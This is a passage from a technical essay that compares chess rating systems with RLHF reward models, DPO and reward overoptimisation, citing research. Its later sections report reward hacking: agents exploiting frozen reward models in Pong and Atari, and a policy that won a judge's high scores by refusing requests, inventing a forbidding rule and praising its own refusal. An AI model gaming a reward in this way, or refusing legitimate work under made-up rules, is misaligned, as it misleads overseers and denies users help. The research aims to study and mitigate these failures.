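A wrong model can also produce errors that remain under both methods, however many games are played. Tang and colleagues constructed an example with five players, here called A to E from strongest to weakest. B is stronger than C by any reasonable standard. It beats C 60% of the time and does better than C against D, and both beat E 99% of the time.

Now suppose that only four pairings take place: A against B, B against D, D against E, and C against E. C plays only E, the weakest player, and almost always wins, so the fit puts C 4.60 units above E. B never plays E, so the fit can compare them only through D. B beats D 70% of the time, but D beats E only 51% of the time, so the fit puts B just 0.89 units above E. The fitted scores therefore give C a 98% chance of beating B, when the true chance is 40%.

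With unlimited data, the batch fit gives this answer, and Elo approaches it as the step size shrinks and the games accumulate. The mistake doesn't show up in the win totals, since every player's predicted wins match their actual wins exactly, or in the usual confidence intervals. When Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 games on this schedule and resampled them, the interval for B ran from 0.72 to 1.17 and the interval for C from 4.18 to 4.68. Thousands more games on the same schedule would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. A few games between B and C would be enough to show the mistake.

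Random pairings avoid this failure. Tang and colleagues prove that when all pairs of players are equally likely to meet, the fit ranks players by their average win rate. That ranking is correct if stronger players do at least as well as weaker ones against every opponent, as they do in this example.

### Unbeaten players and separate groups

With very little data, a batch fit can fail to give usable scores. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives the example of a player, A, who beats B five times out of five. If p is A's chance of winning, the probability of these results is p⁵, which is highest when p = 1. In the Bradley-Terry model, a certain win requires an infinite lead. Elo avoids this because it changes the ratings by a finite amount after each of the five games. Starting from equal ratings with K = 16, it would give A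 a lead of 73 points and a predicted score of 0.60.

If B wins the sixth game, A's lead in the batch fit falls from infinity to log 5, or 280 points.

The same failure can affect whole groups. Butler and Whelan cite Ford's 1957 condition that finite scores exist only if the players cannot be split into two groups where one group won every game between them. If A and B have each beaten the other, C and D have each beaten the other, and A has beaten C in the only game between the pairs, then the fit gives both A and B an infinite lead over both C and D. A full baseball season, with 2,430 games among 30 teams, easily meets the condition. Glickman notes that the problem arises with incomplete schedules, sparse preference studies and online rankings with a steady stream of new items.

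The usual remedy is to add imaginary results. Newman's version is equivalent to giving each player one win and one loss against an average opponent. Glickman describes the same idea as a "phantom player" and lets the analyst choose how much weight the imaginary games get. Alternatively, the analyst can add δ wins for each side to every pair's record. After a single real win, the predicted chance of another is then (1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ), so the analyst can choose δ by deciding what that chance should be. With δ = 1, one win gives a probability of two thirds, and five wins out of five give six sevenths, which corresponds to a lead of 311 points.

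Adding imaginary results also reduces the error from a lucky start, but only a little. For the player who won 8 of 10 games, adding one win and one loss reduces the error from 241 points to 191, while the 90 real games reduced it to 21. The adjustment also lowers the ratings of players who really are good enough to win 8 of 10, because it contains no information about who was lucky.

When two groups have never played each other, the data don't determine the gap between their ratings, rather than pushing it to infinity. The gap between a reward model's scores on different prompts is undetermined in the same way. *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) states that each connected group needs one extra condition, such as fixing one member's score. Butler and Whelan call the fitted probability of a win across the groups "arbitrary", because any value from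 0 to 1 is consistent with the data.

A phantom player also makes these scores finite and unique by linking both groups to the same imaginary opponent, but this link is an assumption. If one chess club consists of grandmasters and another of beginners, and each club's members play only among themselves and win about half their games, the adjusted fit rates everyone as average. Elo does the same if everyone starts with the same rating. Both methods miss the difference in strength between the clubs, which would become clear once the clubs played each other.

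## How far is a reward model like a chess rating?

Reward models use the same kind of scale as chess ratings. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. They compared the predicted reward to the Elo scale because the gap between two clips' rewards gives the chance that a person prefers one to the other. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, also describe a reward model as giving each answer an Elo score.

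A reward model's scores are similar in meaning to chess ratings, but they are updated differently. Christiano and colleagues fitted their networks to all the comparisons collected so far, and kept collecting more during training, which turned out to matter. Because a labeller can press the wrong button even when the choice is easy, they also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This limits the predicted chance of winning to 95%, however large the gap in scores. Elo's formula has no such limit.

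The bigger differences are in how many comparisons each item gets and in what one comparison changes.

### One game per player

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward models with Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-model dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

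Suppose a dataset has 10,000 answers in 5,000 pairs. Fitting a separate score to each answer would be like rating the players in 5,000 two-member chess clubs that had each held one game. Every winner would be unbeaten and so get an infinite lead over the loser, and no games would connect one club to another.

A reward model gets around this by computing scores from the text. Sports analysts do something similar when they estimate a new team's strength from its line-up or funding before it has played. In the simplest version, the score of an answer y is

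s(y) = θ · φ(y)

where φ(y) is the answer's embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent the text, and θ is a list of weights. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. All answers share the same weights, so a comparison that changes the weights can change any score.

### How one comparison moves other scores

Suppose a person compares A with B, and the weights take one step of gradient ascent on that result, as in the derivation of the Elo update. The score of any answer C then changes by

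μ × (S − E) × φ(C) · (φ(A) − φ(B))

S − E is again the actual result minus the predicted one. In chess the last factor is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for everyone else, which gives the Elo rule. In a reward model this factor can be large even for answers that nobody has compared.

In this example, an embedding has two entries, one for whether the answer is correct and one for whether it sounds confident. All the scores start at zero and μ is 0.4. In the first comparison a person prefers A to B, and in the second a person prefers D to C.

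| Answer | Score after A beats B | Score after D beats C |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct and confident | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B: wrong and hesitant | 0 | 0 |
| C: wrong and confident | 0.2 | 0 |
| D: correct and hesitant | 0.2 | 0.4 |

After the first comparison, C scores higher than B, although it is just as wrong and nobody has judged it. The result is equally consistent with a preference for correct answers and a preference for confident ones. The second comparison distinguishes between these preferences and removes the undeserved lead of C and every other confident wrong answer, including answers to prompts that no labeller has seen. A chess federation, by contrast, would have to wait for each overrated player to lose before correcting that player's rating.

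A comparison between other answers can correct an overrated answer's score if it involves the feature responsible for the error, whereas only a chess player's own games can correct their rating. Real embeddings have thousands of unlabeled entries, and training usually changes the embedding too, so it is hard to tell in advance how far a correction will spread.

Sun and colleagues proved that, with this kind of fit, a suitable neural network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided the true score is a smooth enough function of the embedding. The guarantee concerns the average error on comparisons like those in the dataset, so it doesn't cover kinds of answer the dataset lacks. It is also weak for large embeddings. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error bound shrinks like n^(−a/(a+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the length of the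 embedding and a depends on how smooth the true score is. With a = 2 and d = 4,096, a million times as many comparisons would reduce this term by only 0.7%. Reward models learn much faster than that in practice, presumably because human preferences have a simpler structure than the theorem assumes.

Scores can have large errors even when the probabilities are accurate. An error of one percentage point in the probability corresponds to 0.04 points of score near an even match, but 1.1 points between 98.5% and 99.5%.

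Because its weights are shared, a fit of this kind can also rank one answer above another that every labeller preferred. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof of this. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, and ranking the unanimous pair correctly may worsen the fit to the others by more than it improves the fit to that pair. This cannot happen when each answer has its own score and there is data on every pair.

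Sun and colleagues suggest also comparing answers to different prompts, which would help to settle how scores for different prompts relate. Same-prompt comparisons leave this open. They also prove that pairs from different prompts would be easier to judge, because the gaps in quality are larger on average. But the proof assumes that a judge's accuracy depends only on the size of the gap, and it may be harder to say whether a good poem is better than a good tax calculation than to choose between two poems.

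### A preference cycle

Tang and colleagues showed with their five-player example that fitted scores can depend on who plays whom when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Munos and colleagues proved more generally that, unless the model is exactly right, the best-fitting scores depend on how often each answer appears in the dataset, even with unlimited data.

Suppose preferences form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. If the dataset contains only the first two pairs, the fitted reward model scores A log 9 (2.20) points above B, and B the same distance above C. A therefore scores 4.39 points above C, and the model predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time, when the true rate is 10%.

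Adding comparisons between A and C lowers this prediction, but it also spoils the other two.

| A–C comparisons for every 100 of each other pair | Predicted chance that A beats C | Predicted chance that A beats B, and that B beats C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% | 90% |
| 10 | 95% | 81% |
| 50 | 70% | 60% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 34% | 42% |
| True value | 10% | 90% |

When all three pairs are equally common, each answer wins half its comparisons, so the scores are equal and every prediction is 50%. No mix of comparisons leads to scores that predict the preferred answer in all three pairs, because the first score would have to be higher than the second, the second higher than the third, and the third higher than the first.

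Adding near-copies of an answer can also change the ranking. Suppose the dataset gains a second answer practically the same as C, and all pairs are still equally common. B now wins 63% of its comparisons on average, C 50% and A 37%. The fit ranks answers by these averages, so B moves from a tie to first place only because the answer it beats appears twice. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard fit is sensitive to near-copies in this way. Their remedy gives less weight to answers that resemble many others. In a test with AI-written answers to one prompt and AI judges, adding near-copies changed the standard scores much more than the weighted ones.

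Cycles can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. If one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that scores can reproduce every majority preference if and only if there is no such cycle. They also showed that, with at least three labellers, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows.

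That second result is probably less damaging to reward models than it sounds. It assumes that people's rankings are random draws from a certain family of distributions, which includes the case where all rankings are equally likely. This assumption may suit matters of taste, but not arithmetic questions with one right answer. A single cycle among a thousand answers also satisfies the theorem, but would do little harm if all the answers in it were poor.

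Some cyclic preferences may just be mistakes by the judge. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer of them when GPT-4o compared answers in pairs than when the weaker Llama-3.1-8B did.

### Predicting the winner from both answers

An alternative to scoring single answers is a pairwise preference model, which reads the prompt and both answers and predicts which one a person would prefer. It can learn 90% for each pair in the cycle because its three predictions don't have to match a single set of scores. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its prediction for a pair is the share of people who prefer the first answer, however often that pair appears. Munos and colleagues therefore expect that developers can keep such a model between rounds and add new data, whereas they would have to retrain a reward model as the answers change.

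Munos and colleagues train the policy to write answers that beat those of any competing policy under this model. In a summarisation test judged by another language model, the best policy trained this way won 60% of comparisons against one trained with a reward model. They do not treat this as a fair comparison, because the two learned models may also have differed in quality.

A pairwise model costs more to use. Ranking 100 answers takes 100 scores from a reward model but 4,950 predictions if a pairwise model has to judge every pair. Its verdict can also depend on which answer comes first. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each answer a short list of numbers instead of a single score. With two numbers (a, b) per answer, the log-odds that i beats j are

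aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ

Swapping the answers only changes the sign. If b is 1 for every answer, the expression becomes aᵢ − aⱼ, which is the Bradley-Terry model. But the two numbers can also place A, B and C at equal distances around a circle, so that each beats the next 90% of the time. On a test with cyclic preferences, Zhang and colleagues' model was almost always right, while a Bradley-Terry reward model did about as well as guessing. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) extends this idea by separating the cyclic part of preferences from the part that ordinary scores can express.

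Zhang and colleagues' formula can't fill in a missing comparison. If the dataset compares only A with B and B with C, the formula can fit both pairs perfectly and still give A any probability of beating C. The Bradley-Terry model would give 98.8%, which is badly wrong if the preferences form a cycle but right if they follow a single scale. Assuming a single scale is useful when data are sparse. A thousand answers form 499,500 pairs, and under the Bradley-Terry model 999 well-chosen pairs, each compared often enough, could determine all the relative scores, whereas a fully flexible model would need data on every pair.

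In practice, a pairwise model also has shared parameters, so it fills in missing comparisons by extrapolating from similar pairs. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data, its predictions may still depend on which answers people compared. If developers then freeze the model, its predictions can keep favoring a bad answer, as a frozen reward model's can.

### DPO's hidden ratings

Direct preference optimisation trains the policy directly on comparisons, but it still has ratings, which are implicit in the policy's probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method from the Bradley-Terry model.

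The derivation starts from the formula for the ideal RLHF policy, where dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt. It would be very expensive to compute, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, but it is the same for two answers to the same prompt and so cancels when one subtracts their rewards. The Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B becomes

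σ(β log(π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − β log(π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)))

DPO adjusts the policy to make the observed comparisons as probable as possible under this formula. An answer's implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref), which measures how much more likely the answer has become since the start of training.

Suppose three out of four people prefer A to B. The best-fitting reward lead for A over B is log 3, as in any Bradley-Terry fit. With β at 0.5, A's odds against B must rise by a factor of 3², or 9. If the starting policy wrote the two answers equally often, the trained one would write A nine times as often as B. With β at 0.1, the factor would be 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

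The training steps also resemble Elo updates. For each comparison, DPO raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, by an amount proportional to σ(rejected answer's implicit reward − preferred answer's implicit reward). This is the current fit's probability of the wrong result, which corresponds to the winner's S − E in Elo. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

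But the comparisons come from a static dataset. Going through them in small batches adds no evidence, just as going back over ten old chess games adds none, so DPO on a fixed dataset is a one-time rating fit. Rafailov and colleagues expected developers to reuse public datasets, whose answers may come from another model. In his textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert names this reliance on answers from earlier or other models as a likely reason DPO tends to perform worse than methods that sample from the current policy.

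In DPO, an answer is overrated when the policy has become too likely to write it, and that answer may never have been compared with another. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". They also used comparisons to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the training examples that contributed most to this shift largely prevented the harm.

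Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO's implicit rewards can express any Bradley-Terry preferences if the policy can take any set of probabilities. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which it cannot. Three answers have true scores of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has a single adjustable number. Apart from a constant that all three answers share, raising the first answer's implicit reward lowers the second's by the same amount and leaves the third's at zero.

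If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, the fit gives the first a reward of about 1, which is correct relative to the third. The second answer, which is the best, therefore gets −1. With β at 1 and equal starting probabilities, its share of the policy's output falls from 33% to 9%. This happens even with unlimited, perfectly representative judgements of the pairs in the dataset. If all three pairs are equally common, the implicit rewards are −0.43, 0.43 and 0, so the best answer ranks highest, but the first wrongly ranks below the third.

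## What happens to the errors of a reward model that is no longer updated?

An overrated chess player's rating falls as they keep playing. But training a policy against a frozen reward model makes it produce overrated answers more and more often, because they score well. Their scores never fall, because nobody compares these answers with others.

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the starting policy's answers begins by praising the question. People find these answers no better than the rest, but the reward model scores them 5 points higher. A dataset of 5,000 pairs would contain about one such answer, too few to reveal the error. Training to the ideal RLHF policy with β at 0.5 multiplies the odds of such an answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so these answers then make up 69% of the policy's output.

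By that stage the error would be easy to find by asking people to compare answers, but nobody does. In 100 comparisons between one of these flattering answers and an ordinary one, people would prefer the flattering answer about 50 times, while the reward model predicts 99. Underrated answers also stay underrated, and they are harder to notice because the policy stops writing them.

### How much of a high score is error?

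Even small random errors in the reward model matter once answers are selected for high scores. The simplest kind of selection is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

Suppose each answer's score s is its true quality q plus an error ε, where q and ε are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Let

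ρ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(ε))

The covariance of q − ρs with s is Var(q) − ρ(Var(q) + Var(ε)), which is zero. For normal variables like these, zero covariance means independence, so q − ρs averages zero at every value of s. Therefore

average quality of answers with score s = ρ × s

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this formula and shows that it also holds approximately for any other error distribution within a narrow enough range.

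If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, ρ is one half and the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an average score of √2 × 2.51, or 3.55, half of it from quality and half from error.

| Answers to choose from | Average score of the chosen answer | Its true quality | Quality if scores had no error |
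|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The top player in a chess rating list is usually a little overrated for the same reason, but later games remove the excess.

In this model, true quality rises at half the rate of the score, so selecting for higher scores is never harmful. The model alone does not account for overoptimisation, where training continues past the point at which higher scores go with better answers.

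Large errors may be more common than a normal distribution predicts. Suppose the scores are exactly right except that one answer in 1,000, regardless of its quality, gets 10 extra points. Best-of-100 still works well, with an average quality of 2.27, because most sets of 100 answers contain none with the extra points. Best-of-1,000 picks an answer with the extra points 63% of the time. Going from best-of-100 to best-of-1,000 raises the average score from 3.2 to 7.7 but lowers the average quality to 1.37.

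The harm from these errors also depends on which answers they affect. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares reward models that reverse the ranking of the best answers with ones that reverse the ranking of the worst. When the errors affect the best answers, the policy can look acceptable while it is close to its starting point, but its win rate collapses as it moves further away. Errors among the worst answers do little damage, because a trained policy rarely produces those answers.

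### Answers unlike the training data

We have assumed so far that the errors stay the same size during training, but in practice they tend to grow, because the policy moves towards answers that the dataset covers poorly. Coverage is how well the dataset's comparisons represent the answers that the trained policy will give.

Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. To put numbers on this, suppose true quality is 4x − x², where x is the length in hundreds of words, and the labelled answers all have 100 words or fewer. Over that range, the line 3x is never more than 0.25 from the true quality, so a reward model that learned it would do very well on held-out comparisons. True quality peaks at 4 at 200 words, where the model's score is 6, and falls back to zero at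 400 words, where the score is 12.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) measured this decline in a summarisation task, using a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It tracked how often the smaller, frozen reward model agreed with the gold model about the policy's latest answers. As the KL divergence from the starting policy grew, agreement fell towards 50%, which is no better than guessing. The frozen model's scores kept rising while the gold scores collapsed.

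### Labels gathered only at the start

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested what happens without later labels, using simulated robots and Atari games. They normally collected comparisons throughout training, at a gradually falling rate. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy at the start. For the Atari games, they also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that judgements of current play had enough influence. This is a little like how Elo discounts old games.

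"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested this by gathering all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout it. The total stayed about the same, at 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, and a program labelled them using the true reward. The paper plots a learning curve for each of the eight robot tasks and seven games, and describes the performance with early labels as poor. It explains that the agent meets different situations as it improves, so a reward model trained on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward.

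In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and could keep a rally going indefinitely by repeating the same sequence of shots. A likely reason is that an untrained player loses almost every point, so the early clips showed many lost points and few won ones. A single comparison between an endless rally and a winning shot would have been informative, but no agent was producing either during labelling.

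The number of labels hardly changed, so the experiment is good evidence that their timing matters. But it is an extreme case, because the labelled behaviour came from an agent that moved at random. RLHF usually starts with a language model that already writes sensible answers, some of which resemble the trained policy's.

### New agents and old reward models

In a follow-up study, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games, with up to 6,800 comparisons spread over training. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps.

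Even though the new agents had a fully trained reward model from the first step, they did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents trained alongside a reward model that was still learning. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted return rose sharply while the game score plummeted. Ibarz and colleagues plotted these two measures for only one run per game.

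In most games, the frozen reward models' total predictions over 1,000 steps matched the game score reasonably well. The match was looser over 25 steps, and Ibarz and colleagues think agents could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong time. For example, if a reward model gives points for approaching a treasure rather than for picking it up, an agent can repeatedly approach the same treasure. Comparisons also record only which clip is better, so rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same label as rewards of 10 and 100.

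When labelling continued, Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in performance but no persistent exploitation of the reward model. Once the agent often used a trick that exploited the model, the trick appeared in the clips sent for comparison and was rated worse than the alternatives.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause of such failures in simpler tasks. In one, an agent earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The original agents spent most of their time there, so the dataset contained little about the outer room, and some reward models gave parts of it very high scores by accident. Some new agents did substantially better than the original agents, but almost as many did substantially worse and earned close to nothing. Averaging five reward models removed the problem in this task.

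In a task where a simulated cheetah learns to run, they also varied how long the agent trained between rounds of labelling, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With more training, the original agent ran better, but new agents trained on its frozen reward model ran worse. One hypothesis is that the comparisons then came mostly from good running and showed little of how to get from bad running to good. The same change had no clear effect in the two-room task. Still, the cheetah result suggests that on-policy comparisons can make a reward model reliable for one policy without making it safe to reuse for another.

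### The rise and fall of the gold score

Measuring overoptimisation in language models precisely would have taken too many human labels, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised answers against each frozen smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

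The gold score typically rose and then fell. Two simple formulas fitted the curves well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the starting policy's score set to zero, they are

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Setting each formula's slope to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

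Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers. It still predicted the gold scores well when they tested it on samples of up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the results were known.

The α term matches the selection effect. In the normal model above, the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing from 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 answers gives a true quality between 0.92 and 0.95 times d, so quality rises almost linearly with d. Independent normal errors reduce the slope but never bend the curve downwards. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the downward bend mainly to answers outside the training distribution.

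One of their examples shows what the decline can look like. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, a reward model with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored much higher than the sponge but the gold model scored much lower. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The gold model also makes errors, so its scores are only a substitute for human opinion.

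Training the reward models on more comparisons raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

Larger reward models also did better. Their β was smaller, so the gold score fell more slowly. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

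### What later experiments have changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar rise and fall with DPO and related methods, which do not train a separate reward model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes overoptimisation as persisting across all these approaches.

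Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theory, answers have independent, normally distributed qualities with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the rest, so the most anyone can gain is the quality of the best of 2M answers. Moving a KL divergence of K from the starting policy imposes a second limit. If every answer in the dataset is relevant to the prompt, the gain is at most

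σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2M)))

This holds for any method of fitting the reward model. The gain is limited to 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 37%. The formula also implies that the KL divergence worth allowing grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The theory leaves out generalisation, the main advantage of reward models over chess ratings, so it needed an experimental test. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs (M), and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached. For the smallest model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and one based on log M explained 99.0%, compared with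 57% for a straight line in M. The square root fit the larger models better. With either curve, returns from a bigger static dataset diminish quickly. The theory assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the answers' quality, so it doesn't limit what they could gain by choosing new pairs during training.

Policies can learn to manipulate a reward model's scoring by trial and error, without planning to. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do it deliberately, but later work shows that a fairly small model can learn an elaborate trick. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against frozen judges that had learned from a gold judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Some of these judges reasoned in writing before giving a score, and the policies trained on them eventually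 scored very well with the gold judge too. One policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, did this by refusing the request, inventing a rule that forbade it, and adding a note that praised the refusal. Fresh labels from gpt-oss-120b would not have corrected this behaviour, because that judge also gave it high scores.

This does not mean that training on a frozen reward model usually makes a policy worse. The table gives results from Ono and colleagues for a standard reinforcement learning method. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which the gold model rated the policy's answer above a human-written one.

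| Task and policy | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% |

Training improved every summarisation policy, three of them greatly. It made policies worse at following general instructions, although the 3B policy's decline is not much larger than the variation between runs. Ono and colleagues chose the training settings that scored best with the gold model, so a developer without fresh labels might get worse results.

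### Would a KL penalty or a larger reward model have helped?

Two differences from modern RLHF might explain the 2017 experiment's strange results. Christiano and colleagues didn't penalise the agent for moving away from its starting policy, and their reward models were tiny, with two layers of 64 units in the one for the robots. A KL penalty might have kept the agent away from behaviour that the reward model overrated, and a larger network might have generalised better from the early comparisons.

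The penalty is a weak explanation for that failure. The starting policy acted at random, so an agent that stayed close to it would have learned very little. Staying close makes more sense for a language model, because its starting policy is competent.

But the penalty also limits gains in quality, and in the normal model it limits them as much as it limits gains in error. The ideal policy weights each answer by e^(s/β), which is e^(q/β) × e^(ε/β). When the standard deviations are both 1, this raises average quality and average error by 1/β each, which is 2 points when β is 0.5 and 1 point when β is 1. A larger penalty therefore makes the increase in score smaller, but half of that increase is still error.

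Gao and colleagues found much the same in practice. Policies trained with different penalties had the same gold score at the same KL divergence, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Stopping early can still be valuable. In Ono and colleagues' experiments with Pythia 1B, the gold score collapsed when the penalty was very small. With a penalty ten times larger, the score still peaked and then declined, at a KL divergence of around 100. Liu and colleagues found that adding a penalty did not prevent their policies from exploiting judges that gave scores without reasoning first.

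A developer has to know where true quality peaks to choose a good penalty or stopping point. The frozen reward model can't be used to find that peak, because its scores are still rising at that point. Someone has to judge the policy's new answers, and these judgements are fresh labels even if the developer uses them only to decide when to stop.

The argument about size has better support. Besides the slower decline that Gao and colleagues measured, Liu and colleagues found that larger non-reasoning judges generally delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak. But every policy trained on such a judge eventually exploited it severely, even when the judge was the largest, with 14 billion parameters. That judge agreed closely with the gold judge on held-out answers, scoring 0.88 where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the policies eventually received its top mark of 9 while their marks from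 the gold judge fell.

A larger reward model and a KL penalty would therefore probably have made the 2017 failures milder or delayed them, at least with a competent starting policy. Neither would have supplied the comparison between a long rally and a winning shot that the Pong agent's reward model lacked. One round of new labels may not be enough. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updates corrected a reward model that predicted only scores, but each time the policy overoptimised against it again within 200 training steps.

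## How much can be recovered without new preference labels?

Collecting human comparisons is slow and expensive, so developers try to get more out of the ones they already have. One method is on-policy sampling, in which the current policy generates answers and a frozen reward model scores them. Another is to make training more cautious, so that the policy avoids answers that the comparisons give little information about. Both methods can produce a better policy from the same dataset, but neither adds evidence about the answers the reward model overrates, so their scores stay too high.

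### New answers, old comparisons

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested how much on-policy sampling helps when the preference data stay the same. (This is a different group from the one that tested Elo ratings.) A gold model with 11 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers from four public datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. The offline method trained a policy directly on these pairs. The online method trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs, froze it, and then used it to choose the better answer in each pair written by the current policy.

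Both methods used the IPO loss. It resembles DPO but sets a fixed target for the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one, whereas DPO always rewards a larger lead. The policies and the frozen preference models each had 770 million parameters. The gold model compared each policy's answers with those of a fixed baseline.

As the KL divergence from the starting policy grew, the win rates of both methods rose and then fell. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues tried many training settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, so better tuning probably doesn't explain the online method's advantage.

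This result needs explaining because the online policy's labels came from a model whose only preference data was the offline policy's dataset. In most reinforcement learning, by contrast, an online learner receives real rewards that an offline learner does not.

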